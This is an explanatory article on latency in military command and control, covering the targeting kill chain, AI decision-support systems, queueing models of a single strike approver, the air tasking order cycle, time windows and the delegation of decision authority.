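# Command and control latency and automated decision support

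## Military decision chains and automated decision support

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. Much of it consists of passing a question up to someone entitled to answer it and passing the answer down to someone who can act. The decision chain is the sequence of steps and people involved in detecting something, acting on it and checking whether the action worked. Each step takes time, and the latency of a case is the total time it spends in the chain, including waiting.

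Researchers have long disagreed about how much C2 should cover. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) defined C2 by what is done rather than who does it, as a set of functions that fix the bounds within which people act. They distinguished it from sensemaking (working out what is going on) and from execution, and argued that it doesn't require a hierarchy or even one person in charge. This definition is useful for thinking about software, which can take over a function without changing anyone's rank. In a targeting cell, though, C2 is hard to separate from sensemaking, because whoever approves a strike also accepts someone's account of what the target is.

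### Commander, staff, operator, approver

US doctrine specifies who does what in a joint operation. The joint force commander sets objectives, priorities and the acceptable level of risk. Component commanders for air, land and sea serve under the joint force commander. The staff prepare decisions for these commanders. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the intelligence directorate decides what to collect and analyse first, the operations directorate helps the commander direct the fighting, and the staff judge advocate (a military lawyer) advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which direct when and how forces may fight.

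An operator is anyone who works with a system's output, such as the person watching a drone's video feed. An approver is the person with authority to accept or reject a proposed action, and is often not the commander. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a joint force commander may delegate authority over urgent targets to the air component commander, who may pass it down to the director of the air operations center or to the chief of its combat operations division, the team that runs the current day's flying. For missions already on an approved plan, the crew normally has authority to engage, so a pilot can be both operator and approver. If the expected harm to civilians or their property exceeds set criteria, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

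### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Most air attacks in a large campaign are planned days ahead. The air tasking order, which assigns every aircraft its missions, normally covers 24 hours and takes roughly 72 to 96 hours to develop. Staffs therefore work on about five orders at once: one under assessment, one in execution and three at successive stages of preparation.

In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks through this fixed cycle. They study the enemy's systems, select targets, match weapons to them and estimate the side effects. The commander then approves, amends or rejects a prioritized list. Some of the resulting targets have a set time of attack, and others are "on call", with a planned response but no set time.

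Dynamic targeting handles targets identified too late to be included in the order already being carried out. The target may be one that nobody expected, or a known one that was left off the target list and has since become important or reachable. The U.S. Air Force considers it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Its doctrine includes the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a planned time to trap an enemy column. If the column moves faster than expected, the bridge becomes an urgent, dynamic target.

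Formally, deliberate and dynamic targeting differ only in timing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standards of intelligence work for both, but acknowledge that staff may know less about a dynamic target before the attack. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it. Much depends on what counts as enough, which someone has to judge under time pressure when the target is dynamic.

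### A missile launcher, step by step

The standard example of an urgent target is a mobile ballistic missile launcher, a large truck that leaves its hiding place, fires and drives off. The force usually knows that such launchers exist but not where they are. US doctrine classes them as time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or valuable that the joint force commander will divert sensors and weapons from other work to hit them. Only that commander may put a target in this class. Suppose the commander has done so in advance, and an unarmed surveillance drone is circling over a wooded valley.

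The sequence soldiers call the kill chain has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. It began as a line in a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the Air Force, about finding, fixing or tracking, and targeting anything that moves on Earth; "engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

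In the *find* step, the drone is over this valley because intelligence staff judged it a likely hiding place and wrote it into the collection plan. The drone's operator notices a long vehicle under the trees and reports it. Staff then judge whether the vehicle needs quick action, can wait for the deliberate process, or matches something already planned. If it is not a target, they discard the report or put the vehicle on the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. Here they pass on a nomination, a candidate target for others to examine, which so far consists only of a location and a suspicion.

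In the fix stage, the combat operations team points more sensors at the vehicle, which may mean diverting an aircraft from another task. Analysts compare the feeds to reach positive identification, based on observed characteristics such as the vehicle's shape or its electronic emissions. They refine the location until it is accurate enough for a weapon and estimate the window of vulnerability, the period in which the launcher will remain open to attack. The next people in the chain receive the identification, the coordinates and this estimate, which in effect sets their deadline.

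In the *track* step, sensor operators keep the launcher in view and update the deadline as the launcher moves. If it disappears into a tunnel, the team normally has to fix it again and may have to find it again. Tracking continues through the remaining steps until someone has established what the attack achieved. It provides those steps with the launcher's current position and assurance that it is still the same launcher.

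*Target.* Most of the decision-making happens in this step. Operations staff validate the launcher by checking that attacking it fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that it is on no restricted list. Targeting specialists choose a weapon and estimate the damage to people and property nearby. Others make sure that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. The staff then draw up options and recommend one, and the approver decides. The Air Force warns that this can be the lengthiest step because it has so many requirements, and recommends doing parts of it in parallel with the earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using a purely numerical rule to decide on strikes that may kill civilians, so a low casualty estimate is not enough to authorize one. The step produces an approved way of attacking the launcher.

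In the engage step, a controller sends the order to the crew of a strike aircraft, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues until the attack, because a bus pulling up beside the launcher could change the decision. The crew then release the weapon and report.

In the *assess* phase, sensors observe the target area again and analysts make a first estimate of the damage. A confirmed miss may justify an immediate second attack if the target is important enough and a weapon is available. Otherwise, commanders generally wait for a fuller assessment before ordering another strike.

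The number of people in this chain can vary widely. If the drone had carried its own missile, the find and fix steps could have happened almost simultaneously, and approval could have followed with much less coordination. Public doctrine does not specify how many minutes each person should have. The more detailed procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which has restricted distribution.

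U.S. Air Force doctrine lists the risks of deciding quickly: attacking friendly troops, harming civilians, striking the same target twice with different units, using an unsuitable munition, and sending in aircrews without their usual protection. Commanders have no formula for weighing these against the risk that the launcher fires or escapes. The doctrine's main remedy is to settle as much as possible beforehand, so that the people on duty already know what the commander wants and how much risk is acceptable.

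### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Militaries now want software to shorten each of these steps. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, when people coordinated everything by hand, it took 15 to 20 minutes or longer from an observer spotting a target to the guns opening fire. The ministry hopes AI will shorten each stage without replacing any, with a human "in the loop", meaning a person must approve before anything is fired.

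An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) uses AI to gather and interpret data and propose options, while a person makes the decision. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example. Computerised decision support goes back to the 1970s, when it ran largely on hand-built decision trees. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that newer systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) define an AI-DSS by six functions: taking in data of all kinds, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays and reports, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing one body of knowledge among many people, and connecting directly to existing systems.

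In the valley, the software might mark the vehicle "probable launcher", rank it above eleven other candidates and suggest the nearest suitable aircraft. Each of these outputs is an interpretation of the data that the approver has to accept or reject. Once the approver says yes, the same software might also format and send the order.

Autonomous weapon systems differ from decision-support systems in that a person activates them but need not decide on each target. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief that draws on the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes these weapons as able to identify, track and attack targets without further human intervention. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and given comparatively little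 attention to decision support. Wood and colleagues argue for considering the two separately, because objections to one kind of system do not always apply to another. Most of the concerns they collect about decision support involve the person using it, such as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

The distinction describes machines well, but it describes what happens in a control room less reliably. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but only when their operators activate that mode, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. A crew could leave the automatic mode off and approve each engagement by hand. But if the system's classifications have been right all week and the crew have a few seconds for each one, they may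 approve every engagement. A human would then formally have made every decision, but the system would fire at the same targets as in automatic mode, slightly later.

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of the nominations are wrong. An approver who catches 40 of the errors lets 10 mistaken attacks through. An approver who catches none lets through all 50, the same as having no approver, yet the log records 1,000 human approvals. An outsider can't tell much from the approval rate alone, because a rate near 100 per cent could mean that nobody is checking, or that the recommendations are very good and somebody checks them all. The outsider would need to find out whether the approver would have stopped a wrong recommendation.

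Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds. Both claims can be true, but speeding up the other steps can put pressure on human review. In an illustrative 20-minute chain, the approver spends two minutes on the case. If software cuts the other 18 minutes to one, the approver's share of the total rises from a tenth to two thirds, and anyone who wants a still faster chain will look there next. The faster chain may also deliver more cases. At two minutes each, three nominations an hour require six minutes of review, but forty require 80 minutes. The approver then has to spend less time on each case, let a queue build up, turn some cases away or get help.

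## How delay is measured and when a decision comes too late

Approvers are only one source of delay. Before a case reaches them, it spends time on a radio link, on an analyst's screen and in a queue, and more time passes before the decision reaches the crew. Anyone who wants to shorten the chain has to find out where the time goes and how much time the target allows. Saving a minute may matter a great deal if the target is a launcher about to drive off, but even ten minutes may make no difference if it is a bridge.

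### The parts of latency

Latency has four parts. Transmission is the time a report or order takes to reach its recipient. Processing is the time people or machines spend working on the case, for instance measuring coordinates or choosing a weapon. Waiting is the time the case spends with nobody working on it. Approval is the time the approver takes to decide the case or send it back.

In *An Abstract Process and Metrics Model for Evaluating Unified Command and Control*, Lenahan (2004), an engineer at the US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command, divides the delay at each step of the command and control chain into six parts. These are the time spent gathering data, analysing them, getting a decision, passing on the result, sitting in a queue, and waiting for a person or machine that is busy elsewhere. The latency of the chain is the sum of these delays over all its steps.

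When steps follow one another, their times are added together. When staff work in parallel, only the slowest branch counts. If a lawyer takes six minutes to review a case while a weapons specialist takes ten, together they add ten minutes, and even an instant answer from the lawyer would save no time. Planners call the longest sequence of dependent steps the critical path, and saving time outside it does not reduce latency.

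To separate waiting time from review time, an approval log has to record when the approver opened the case, as well as when the request went in and when the answer came out. Suppose a commander answers a request after 40 minutes, having spent 38 of them in another meeting and two reading the case. Without the opening time, the log will show 40 minutes of "decision time". A better display could save at most two of those minutes, whereas a deputy with authority to answer might save most of the other 38.

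Throughput, the number of cases completed per hour or day, is different from latency. If ten people each work on a case for six minutes and then hand it on, every case takes an hour, but once they are all busy they finish one every six minutes. A second team of ten would double the throughput and leave the latency at an hour. In *Development and Application of a Methodology for System Effectiveness Analysis*, an MIT report to the US Navy, Levis (1985) borrows a comparison from J. S. Lawson, who wrote about time in command systems in 1981. Lawson likened a system's tempo, the rate at which it acts, to a circuit's bandwidth, and its response time to the delay in the signal.

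Little's theorem, which Lenahan includes among his basic equations, connects latency and throughput. It is N = λT, where N is the average number of cases in the chain, λ (lambda) is the rate at which they arrive and T is the average time each one spends there. If six nominations arrive per hour and each takes 20 minutes, two are in the chain on average. The theorem holds for almost any arrangement, provided the chain keeps up with its arrivals, so it can be used to check reported figures. A headquarters that claims to handle 30 cases an hour in ten minutes each should have about five open on average, so if a visitor counts 40 day after day, at least one of those figures is wrong.

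### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Staff spend 72 hours preparing each daily air tasking order (the latency) but release one every 24 hours (the throughput). By Little's theorem, three orders are therefore in preparation at any time, out of the five in work. In *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, three US Air Force majors, at first modelled only three overlapping orders and couldn't find the repeating pattern of work they expected. When they included all five, a clear 24-hour pattern appeared.

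Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco set out the stages with a countdown to the start of execution:

| Stage | Hours before execution | Duration | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Air operations directive, the commander's instructions for that day's flying |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Prioritized list of targets |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Master air attack plan |
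| Order production and dissemination | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Air tasking order, with special instructions and airspace rules |
| Execution | 0 | 24 hours | Missions flown |
| Assessment | During and after execution | Not fixed | Damage assessments and mission reports |

Weaponeering means working out which weapons each target needs. Allocation means sharing out the aircraft, crews and tankers. In the order-production stage, staff turn the attack plan into detailed instructions for crews, down to call signs, radio frequencies and which tanker each aircraft will refuel from.

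Order production seems well suited to software, since much of it consists of filling in details in a rigid format. Even if software did it instantly, the cycle would shrink from 72 hours to 66 at most, a saving of about 8 per cent. Each order takes effect at a set time, so finishing it early does not bring any strike forward unless staff also move the earlier deadlines. Otherwise, the crews get their instructions six hours sooner.

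Eliminating a stage can save less time than the stage takes. The four preparatory stages add up to 72 hours, but they occupy only 60 because target development and weaponeering overlap for 12. The flying units have the last 12 hours. Making the 30-hour weaponeering and allocation stage instant would save only 18 hours, because planners would still have to wait until hour 36 for the finished target list.

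Office software cannot shorten some parts of the tasking cycle. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), the cycle's length depends on how long ground crews need to prepare aircraft and how long aircrews need to plan their missions and fly in from distant airfields. The cycle usually takes between 44 and 96 hours, and commanders can adjust it to suit the theatre.

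Conner and colleagues couldn't find a more detailed timetable, so they pieced one together from a 920-page manual and interviews. In it, the component commands submit their nominations 53 hours before execution. Staff check the nominations until 50 hours before execution and merge them into a draft list by hour 48. By hour 43, the draft has gone through a legal and coalition review, a meeting of action officers and a meeting of senior planners. Conner and colleagues consider this series largely redundant. The air commander or a joint board then hears a briefing and approves the list between hours 40 and 39.

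The list stays in draft for about nine hours before anyone finalizes it, which is longer than the entire order-production stage. About three of those hours are a wait between one meeting and the next. The staff may well use that time to prepare the briefing, but a faster computer would do little to shorten the wait because the next meeting starts at a fixed time.

Delays early in the cycle also spread to later steps. Conner and colleagues estimate that a directive issued 30 minutes late may delay the nominations by 30 minutes, or perhaps 15 if people hurry. To explain why such delays accumulate, they use a game devised by the physicist and management writer Eliyahu Goldratt. Players sit in a row, and each in turn rolls a die and passes that many matches to the next player, but nobody can pass on more matches than they hold. The average roll is 3.5, but on the first turn, when nobody further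 down the row has any matches in stock, the fifth player can pass on only the lowest of the five rolls, which averages about 1.6. A low roll holds up everyone further down the row, and a later player's high roll can't make up the loss if that player has too few matches to pass. In later turns, stocks build up between the players, which softens the effect but leaves matches sitting unused.

Because five orders overlap, some hours are much busier than others. Conner and colleagues modelled a war with 600 sorties (flights by one aircraft) a day. At the peaks, the team that produces the order needed twice its allotted staff, as did one of the teams that draw up the attack plan. The workload rose at or just before each main deadline. The researchers took most of the task times from the manual, which gives only notional figures, so they claim no more than a rough order of magnitude. The timing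 of the peaks is more believable than their height because it follows from the deadlines.

In a daily cycle, a new target also has to wait for the next order. On the timetable above, a target nominated just before the deadline at hour 53 could be attacked 53 hours later. One nominated just after the deadline goes into the next day's order, and if its slot falls at the end of that day, the attack will come 101 hours after nomination.

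Dynamic targeting is meant to avoid long waits between a request and a strike. The U.S. Air Force calls it a misperception that requests must reach the operations center 72 to 96 hours ahead, since aircraft can strike within minutes of the information becoming available. That is true for a small number of targets, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that commanders hold back only a few aircraft for such work, and that the system struggles to reshuffle dozens of targets at 24 to 48 hours' notice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them repeatedly saw the commander, General Tommy Franks, frustrated that he could have a few targets hit quickly but had to wait three or four days to have a great many hit.

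### Simulating an urgent target

In 1999 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, set a goal of striking time-sensitive targets in "single digit minutes". Much of the new equipment that followed was bought without considering its effect on the rest of the process. From 2002 the Air Force paid the contractor SRA International to model the whole process. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) describes the work.

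In the 2003 Iraq war, US forces flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, while staff nominated some 30,000 targets in all. If each mission counts as one target, these missions covered just under 3 per cent of the total.

SRA's analysts read the Air Force's procedures, interviewed veterans of the Afghan and Iraq campaigns, and watched staff at work in South Korea, South Carolina and Nevada. They then modeled the process in Extend, a commercial simulation package originally meant for factories. In the model, images arrive from sensors, some lead to target nominations, and the nominations move from desk to desk until someone orders a strike. For each desk, the analysts recorded how long a task waited, how long someone worked on it and how busy that person was. To test a new piece of equipment, they made a copy of the model with only that equipment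 added, ran both versions on the same inputs and compared the results.

In a sample run, cases took between 8.1 and 29.4 minutes, with an average of 19.6. These times include handling the nomination, working out how to attack, getting approval and releasing the orders, but not the earlier search for the target or the aircraft's flight afterwards. The fastest case therefore left less than two minutes of General Jumper's allowance for the attack itself, and the average case took about twice the whole allowance before any aircraft had turned towards the target.

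These figures are an example of the model's output, and Newman and colleagues don't tie them to a particular operation. SRA checked the model mainly by briefing its Air Force customers, asking for their comments and using the model. Coordination data from the Iraq war had only recently arrived, and the analysts still had to incorporate them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how long real cases took, though they are a plausible illustration from people who knew the operations centers well.

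The warning about bottlenecks depends much less on the exact numbers. A new system can work well and leave the total time unchanged, or speed up one step and overload the next, which Newman and colleagues call moving the bottleneck. Suppose one team can measure coordinates for six targets an hour, a second can estimate civilian harm for eight, and an approver can handle twelve. The chain completes six an hour. Software that made the coordinates team ten times faster, at sixty an hour, would raise the chain's output by only a third, to eight an hour, because cases would then pile up waiting for harm estimates.

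For the Air Force's Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment of 2004, SRA used the model to predict what four new systems would add:

| System | What it does | Predicted improvement alone | Predicted improvement in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Centric Collaborative Targeting | Lets sensors on different aircraft cue one another automatically | 18.2 to 83.3% | Further gains, with no overall figure |
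| GRIDLOCK | Matches fresh images to reference images, so that an operator can read off precise coordinates in seconds | 19 to 69% | No separate figure |
| Satellite Communications Interference Response System | Detects and locates jammers | 52% | 65.4 to 77.8% |
| Project Suter III | Combines intelligence and operations against terrorist networks | 7 to 26% | 39 to 51% |

These percentages are predictions, not times measured in the experiment. Newman and colleagues report that the sensor network won funding immediately after the experiment and was due to enter service from 2006, but they give no measured times to compare with the predictions. They also use "improvement" loosely, sometimes for a shorter timeline and sometimes for greater capability. The predicted gain for the sensor network varied more than fourfold with the scenario, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for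 the time a system will save.

The percentage savings from separate systems can't simply be added together, because each new system has less time left to cut. The jammer-locating system alone removed 52 per cent of the time, leaving 48 per cent. Adding the sensor network and GRIDLOCK left between 22 and 35 per cent, so those two systems removed between 28 and 54 per cent of what remained after the first.

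GRIDLOCK was expected to raise throughput fourfold for some targets. It helped only with fixed points on the ground and with weapons that need precise coordinates, but measuring those coordinates had been slow and laborious. If this step was the bottleneck, speeding it up would let many more cases through, even though each one still had to pass every other step. Some of the time that Project Suter III was predicted to save came from skipping checks rather than doing them faster. According to Newman and colleagues, its non-explosive methods often made detailed identification and estimates of civilian harm unnecessary.

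### One approver and a queue

SRA needed a simulation because dozens of desks interact. Some algebra is enough for a single desk, and it explains why waiting time can grow so suddenly.

Suppose one approver handles cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a new one is equally likely at any moment, regardless of when earlier ones arrived. The approver can review an average of μ cases an hour, where μ is larger than λ. Review times are also random. Most are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a case does not help predict how much longer it will take. W is the average time from a case's arrival to the approver's answer, including both waiting and review.

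A new case finds, on average, L others ahead of it, including any that the approver is looking at. Each of these will take another 1/μ hours on average. (A half-finished review counts in full, because the time already spent on it gives no clue to the time left.) The new case then needs 1/μ hours for its own review. So

W = (L + 1)/μ.

Little's theorem says that L = λW. Putting this in gives μW = λW + 1, and therefore

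W = 1/(μ − λ).

Lenahan quotes a more general formula that gives the same result. The average wait before review is λ times the average squared review time, divided by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is λ/μ, the share of the time the approver is busy. For the random reviews described here, the average squared review time is 2/μ², so the average wait is λ/(μ(μ − λ)). Adding the average review time, 1/μ, gives a total of 1/(μ − λ).

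If the approver can review 60 cases an hour and 30 arrive, W is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. On average, a case spends one minute waiting and one minute in review, even though the approver is idle half the time. Cases wait only because they sometimes arrive close together and some reviews run long. If every review took exactly one minute, the average wait would fall from 60 seconds to 30. If the cases also arrived at regular intervals, none would have to wait.

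In the table, the approver's speed stays at 60 an hour and only the number of arrivals changes. In the last column, an answer counts as useless after five minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Approver busy | Average time per case | Cases present on average | Cases taking over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 | 8% |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes | 3 | 29% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 | 61% |
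| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 | 78% |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 | 92% |

Raising arrivals from 30 to 45 an hour adds two minutes to the average delay, while raising them from 57 to 59 adds forty. At 60 or more the queue grows without limit, whether the extra cases come from people or from software. A headquarters that keeps its approver fully occupied will therefore be slow, even if it looks efficient on a staffing chart. Some cases are late even when the average delay is short. At 30 arrivals an hour the average is only two minutes, but one case in twelve misses a five-minute limit.

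Most of the formula's assumptions don't hold in real control rooms. Arrivals often come in bursts, for example when a drone reaches a new area. Suppose 40 cases arrive evenly over 20 minutes and none in the rest of the hour, with each review taking one minute. For 40 arrivals an hour, the formula gives three minutes per case, but the last case to arrive waits about 20 minutes and the average case takes about 11. The formula also assumes that the queue has reached a steady state, which at 59 arrivals an hour would take days, longer than any shift.

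Approvers also don't have to take cases in order. Lenahan allows for rules that put the most important or most perishable case first. These rules can get urgent cases decided in time, but the others wait longer. He also counts a case sent back for correction as a new arrival, because it has to join the queue again. He cites an estimate that 5 per cent of routine tasks and 15 per cent of highly innovative ones produce exceptions. If the approver sends the case back after 15 per cent of reviews, and it returns at once, then at 45 new cases an hour each case takes ten minutes on average instead of four. At 54 new cases an hour, the approver cannot keep up.

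The formula leaves out fatigue, breaks and the possibility that the approver reads faster when the queue is long. It also doesn't account for whether the answers are right, so an approver who said yes to everything after one second would have a good W.

### Time windows

Whether a latency of 20 minutes is acceptable depends on how long the opportunity will last. Suppose analysts expect the missile launcher in the valley to stay put for 25 minutes, and the nearest aircraft needs ten minutes from order to impact. The people in the chain then have 15 minutes to get the order out. On Newman and colleagues' sample figures, some cases would meet that limit, but the average one would miss it by almost five minutes.

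Levis, following Lawson, complained that discussions of command systems assumed information should be timely without saying how timely it had to be. In his report, he addresses this with work from a master's thesis he supervised, Cothier's *Assessment of timeliness in command and control* (1984), which compares two time windows. The system's window runs from the earliest to the latest time at which the force can respond. The mission's window runs from the earliest to the latest time at which a response would serve its purpose. The force can respond usefully only during the time when the two windows overlap.

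If a battery's shells can land between three and nine minutes after detection, and the mission requires an impact between minutes five and twelve, the usable time is minutes five to nine. If the shells can't land before minute thirteen, the decision is too late no matter how quickly the approver reads. A decision can also come too early. In Levis's example, an aircraft carrier may have to wait until a submarine has entered territorial waters before acting.

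Cothier and Levis worked this out for an imaginary artillery battalion protecting a headquarters at the end of a valley. An enemy tank comes up the only road. A forward observer takes two sightings to estimate its position and speed, then sends the estimates to a fire direction center. A computer there calculates where to aim and passes the data to the guns, whose crews can't see the road. The time from detection to impact is the sum of any delay before the observer starts, the time needed to make the estimates, send the information, calculate the aim and set up the guns, and the shell's 36-second flight. The window of opportunity closes when the tank leaves the stretch of road the guns can reach.

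The observer has to choose how much of the window to use for looking. Sightings taken at a wider angle give a better estimate of the tank's speed, and so a better chance of a hit, but they take longer and leave less time to fire. Waiting after the sightings also lowers the chance of a hit, because the tank's exact position becomes less certain with every second.

To measure effectiveness, Cothier and Levis varied the tank's speed, the angle between the sightings and the reliability of the communication links, which could break down or be jammed. For each combination, they calculated the latest possible impact time, the width of the window and the overall probability of destroying the tank. Plotted in three dimensions, the results fill a region that represents everything the system can do. Effectiveness is the fraction of that region's volume where the probability of destroying the tank meets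 the commander's required minimum.

An effectiveness of 0.55 means that 55 per cent of the system's possible performance is good enough. This differs from the chance of stopping the tank, which changes from point to point within the region.

Cothier and Levis compared two ways for a single battery to use the window. The crew could measure once and keep shooting, recalculating each shot from the original estimates, or the observer could look again after every miss and send new estimates. Shooting repeatedly scored 0.55 and looking again scored 0.50. Levis explains that a fast tank leaves a short window, so it is better to measure well once and fire as many shells as possible than to spend time on new measurements.

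The gap is small, and it depends on the model's assumptions that the tank continues its attack as if nobody had fired at it and can't hit back at the battalion. If the driver braked or sped up after the first explosion, the old estimates would be worthless, and looking again would presumably work better. The result is also specific to this road and these guns, so it doesn't justify continuing to fire on old information in general.

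A second comparison used two batteries whose areas of coverage overlapped. Each battery could fire independently as soon as the tank came within reach, or the first could wait until the tank entered the shared area so that both could fire and land their shells together. In both cases the crews worked from a single set of estimates once they started firing. Both options scored about 0.6, although waiting left a much narrower window.

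Levis prefers waiting because it takes fewer shells for the same result and gives the observer time to update the estimates. The tank's crew also don't know that anyone is tracking them, so they have no reason to call for more jamming or start shooting. These are sensible reasons, but the score of 0.6 doesn't include them. A commander who doubted that the tank would reach the shared area at all might reasonably fire at once.

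The measure has two weaknesses. It gives the same weight to common and very rare combinations of speed, angle and reliability, so adding a range of improbable tank speeds would change the score even if the guns stayed the same. It also gives the same credit for barely meeting the requirement as for meeting it comfortably. Levis acknowledges the second problem and suggests weighting the region by the commander's preferences, which would make the score more useful to that commander but harder to compare with other commanders' scores.

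He concludes more broadly that neither a shorter response time nor a wider window makes a system more timely by itself. How crews use the window matters at least as much as its width, and extra speed can do harm if it reduces survivability. For example, a battalion that switched to faster links that the enemy could jam more easily would fire sooner when the links worked but would be unable to fire when they failed.

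## Delegating authority to save time

A commander can shorten a decision chain without faster links or more staff by delegating the right to decide to a subordinate. According to Alberts and Hayes, a decision right belongs to whoever others accept as the authority on a particular choice in particular circumstances, whether because of law, role, custom, merit or force of personality.

Delegating authority is different from moving information or labour. Suppose a colonel must approve every strike and is usually busy. Sending the drone's video to a captain moves information. Asking the captain to check the coordinates and draft a recommendation moves labour, and may save the colonel some reading. In both cases, the strike still has to wait for the colonel's approval. Letting the captain approve strikes removes that wait, but it also means the colonel no longer reviews them.

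The people who officially hold decision rights may not be the ones who exercise them, which Alberts and Hayes attribute partly to tradition, culture and training. A captain who is officially allowed to approve strikes, but whose predecessor lost the job over one, will probably keep phoning the colonel. In an emergency, authority can instead shift down to the commander on the scene. Most modern forces expect a commander caught in an ambush to depart from the plan at once and tell headquarters afterwards.

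### What commanders settle beforehand

Mission command is the broadest form of delegation. The commander states what a subordinate must achieve, why, and how much risk is acceptable, and the subordinate works out how. NATO's *C2 Agility*, a report by researchers from 11 countries, traces it to a time when longer-range weapons forced armies to spread out, so that one general could no longer direct everybody. Some Prussian commanders resisted the change because they preferred to give detailed orders. Most Western armies now say they use mission command, though they differ considerably in how they practise it.

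The subordinate works from the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. Under Australian doctrine, mission command is impossible without one, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues explain in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). For the launchers in the wooded valley, the intent might be to stop them firing on a port before Thursday, risking drones if necessary but sparing the village. With the purpose and limits set in advance, the subordinate chooses where to search and when to strike, and answers for those choices. The commander answers for the order and for the decision to trust that subordinate, because Western doctrine generally lets commanders delegate authority but not their own responsibility.

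Rules of engagement set out when members of a force may use violence. Under the standing US rules, unit commanders may always defend their units against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. Higher authorities can also declare an enemy force hostile, which allows troops to attack anyone they identify as a member of it. The people on the spot must still judge whether a particular truck belongs to that force or a particular driver means harm, and they are accountable for that judgement. The authorities who issued the rules remain accountable for them.

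Target engagement authority determines who may order an attack. An officer may lack the authority to order a strike even when the rules of engagement permit it. A joint force commander might let a brigade commander approve strikes on mortar teams within the brigade's area, provided the staff expect no civilian deaths, and require the brigade to refer all other strikes up for approval. The brigade commander decides whether a strike falls within those limits and, if it does, whether to order it, and is accountable for both decisions. The joint force commander is accountable for setting the limits and choosing who applies them.

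Air defenders often have little time, since a jet flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km in a minute. Their commanders therefore give much of their instruction in one word, the weapons control status. The area air defence commander, or someone acting under that commander's authority, sets it for a region and a period, sometimes with different statuses for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones.

| Status | Aircraft identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as friendly |
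|---|---|---|---|
| Free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Hold | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |

A crew may fire in self-defence under any status, and under "hold" it may also fire on a formal order. "Free" and "tight" differ mainly in what happens when the crew is unsure of a target's identity. A commander who sets "free" accepts in advance that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may be shot down, and answers for that risk, while the crew answers for the identification. No status protects a friendly aircraft that the system has mistaken for an incoming missile, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

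If a battery loses all contact with its headquarters, air defence doctrine also gives the battery's commander full responsibility for engagements, under the rules already in force.

The US Navy's command by negation removes the need to request permission. The officer in tactical command of a group of ships puts warfare commanders in charge of air defence, submarine hunting and other tasks. They act on their own initiative and report what they are doing, and the officer intervenes only to stop or change an action. The division of duties and the general plan are therefore set beforehand, while the warfare commanders decide on individual engagements. They answer for their actions, and the officer in tactical command remains responsible for the group.

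Under command by negation, a warfare commander might announce that a ship will fire in 90 seconds, and the senior officer's silence until then counts as consent. If a message is lost, the ship fires even if the senior officer would have forbidden it, whereas a rule requiring approval would have stopped the shot. Accepting that risk makes sense when a missile is approaching and hesitation could lose the ship, but makes little sense when the target is a bridge that can be attacked later.

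### NATO's model of command approaches

*C2 Agility* describes ways of commanding along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the pattern of interaction (who deals with whom) and the distribution of information. Alberts and Hayes consider the first dimension the most fundamental, because who may decide affects who talks to whom, and both affect who knows what.

Researchers used simulations to test five approaches that an earlier NATO group had defined for several organisations working together. A score of 0.59 means roughly that the organisations succeeded in 59 per cent of the conditions they faced.

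| Approach | How the organisations share decisions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | They act independently and share nothing | 0.09 |
| De-conflicted | They accept limits that keep them out of each other's way | 0.14 |
| Coordinated | They link some of their plans | 0.20 |
| Collaborative | They work from a shared plan | 0.39 |
| Edge | Participants take up decision rights as the situation requires | 0.59 |

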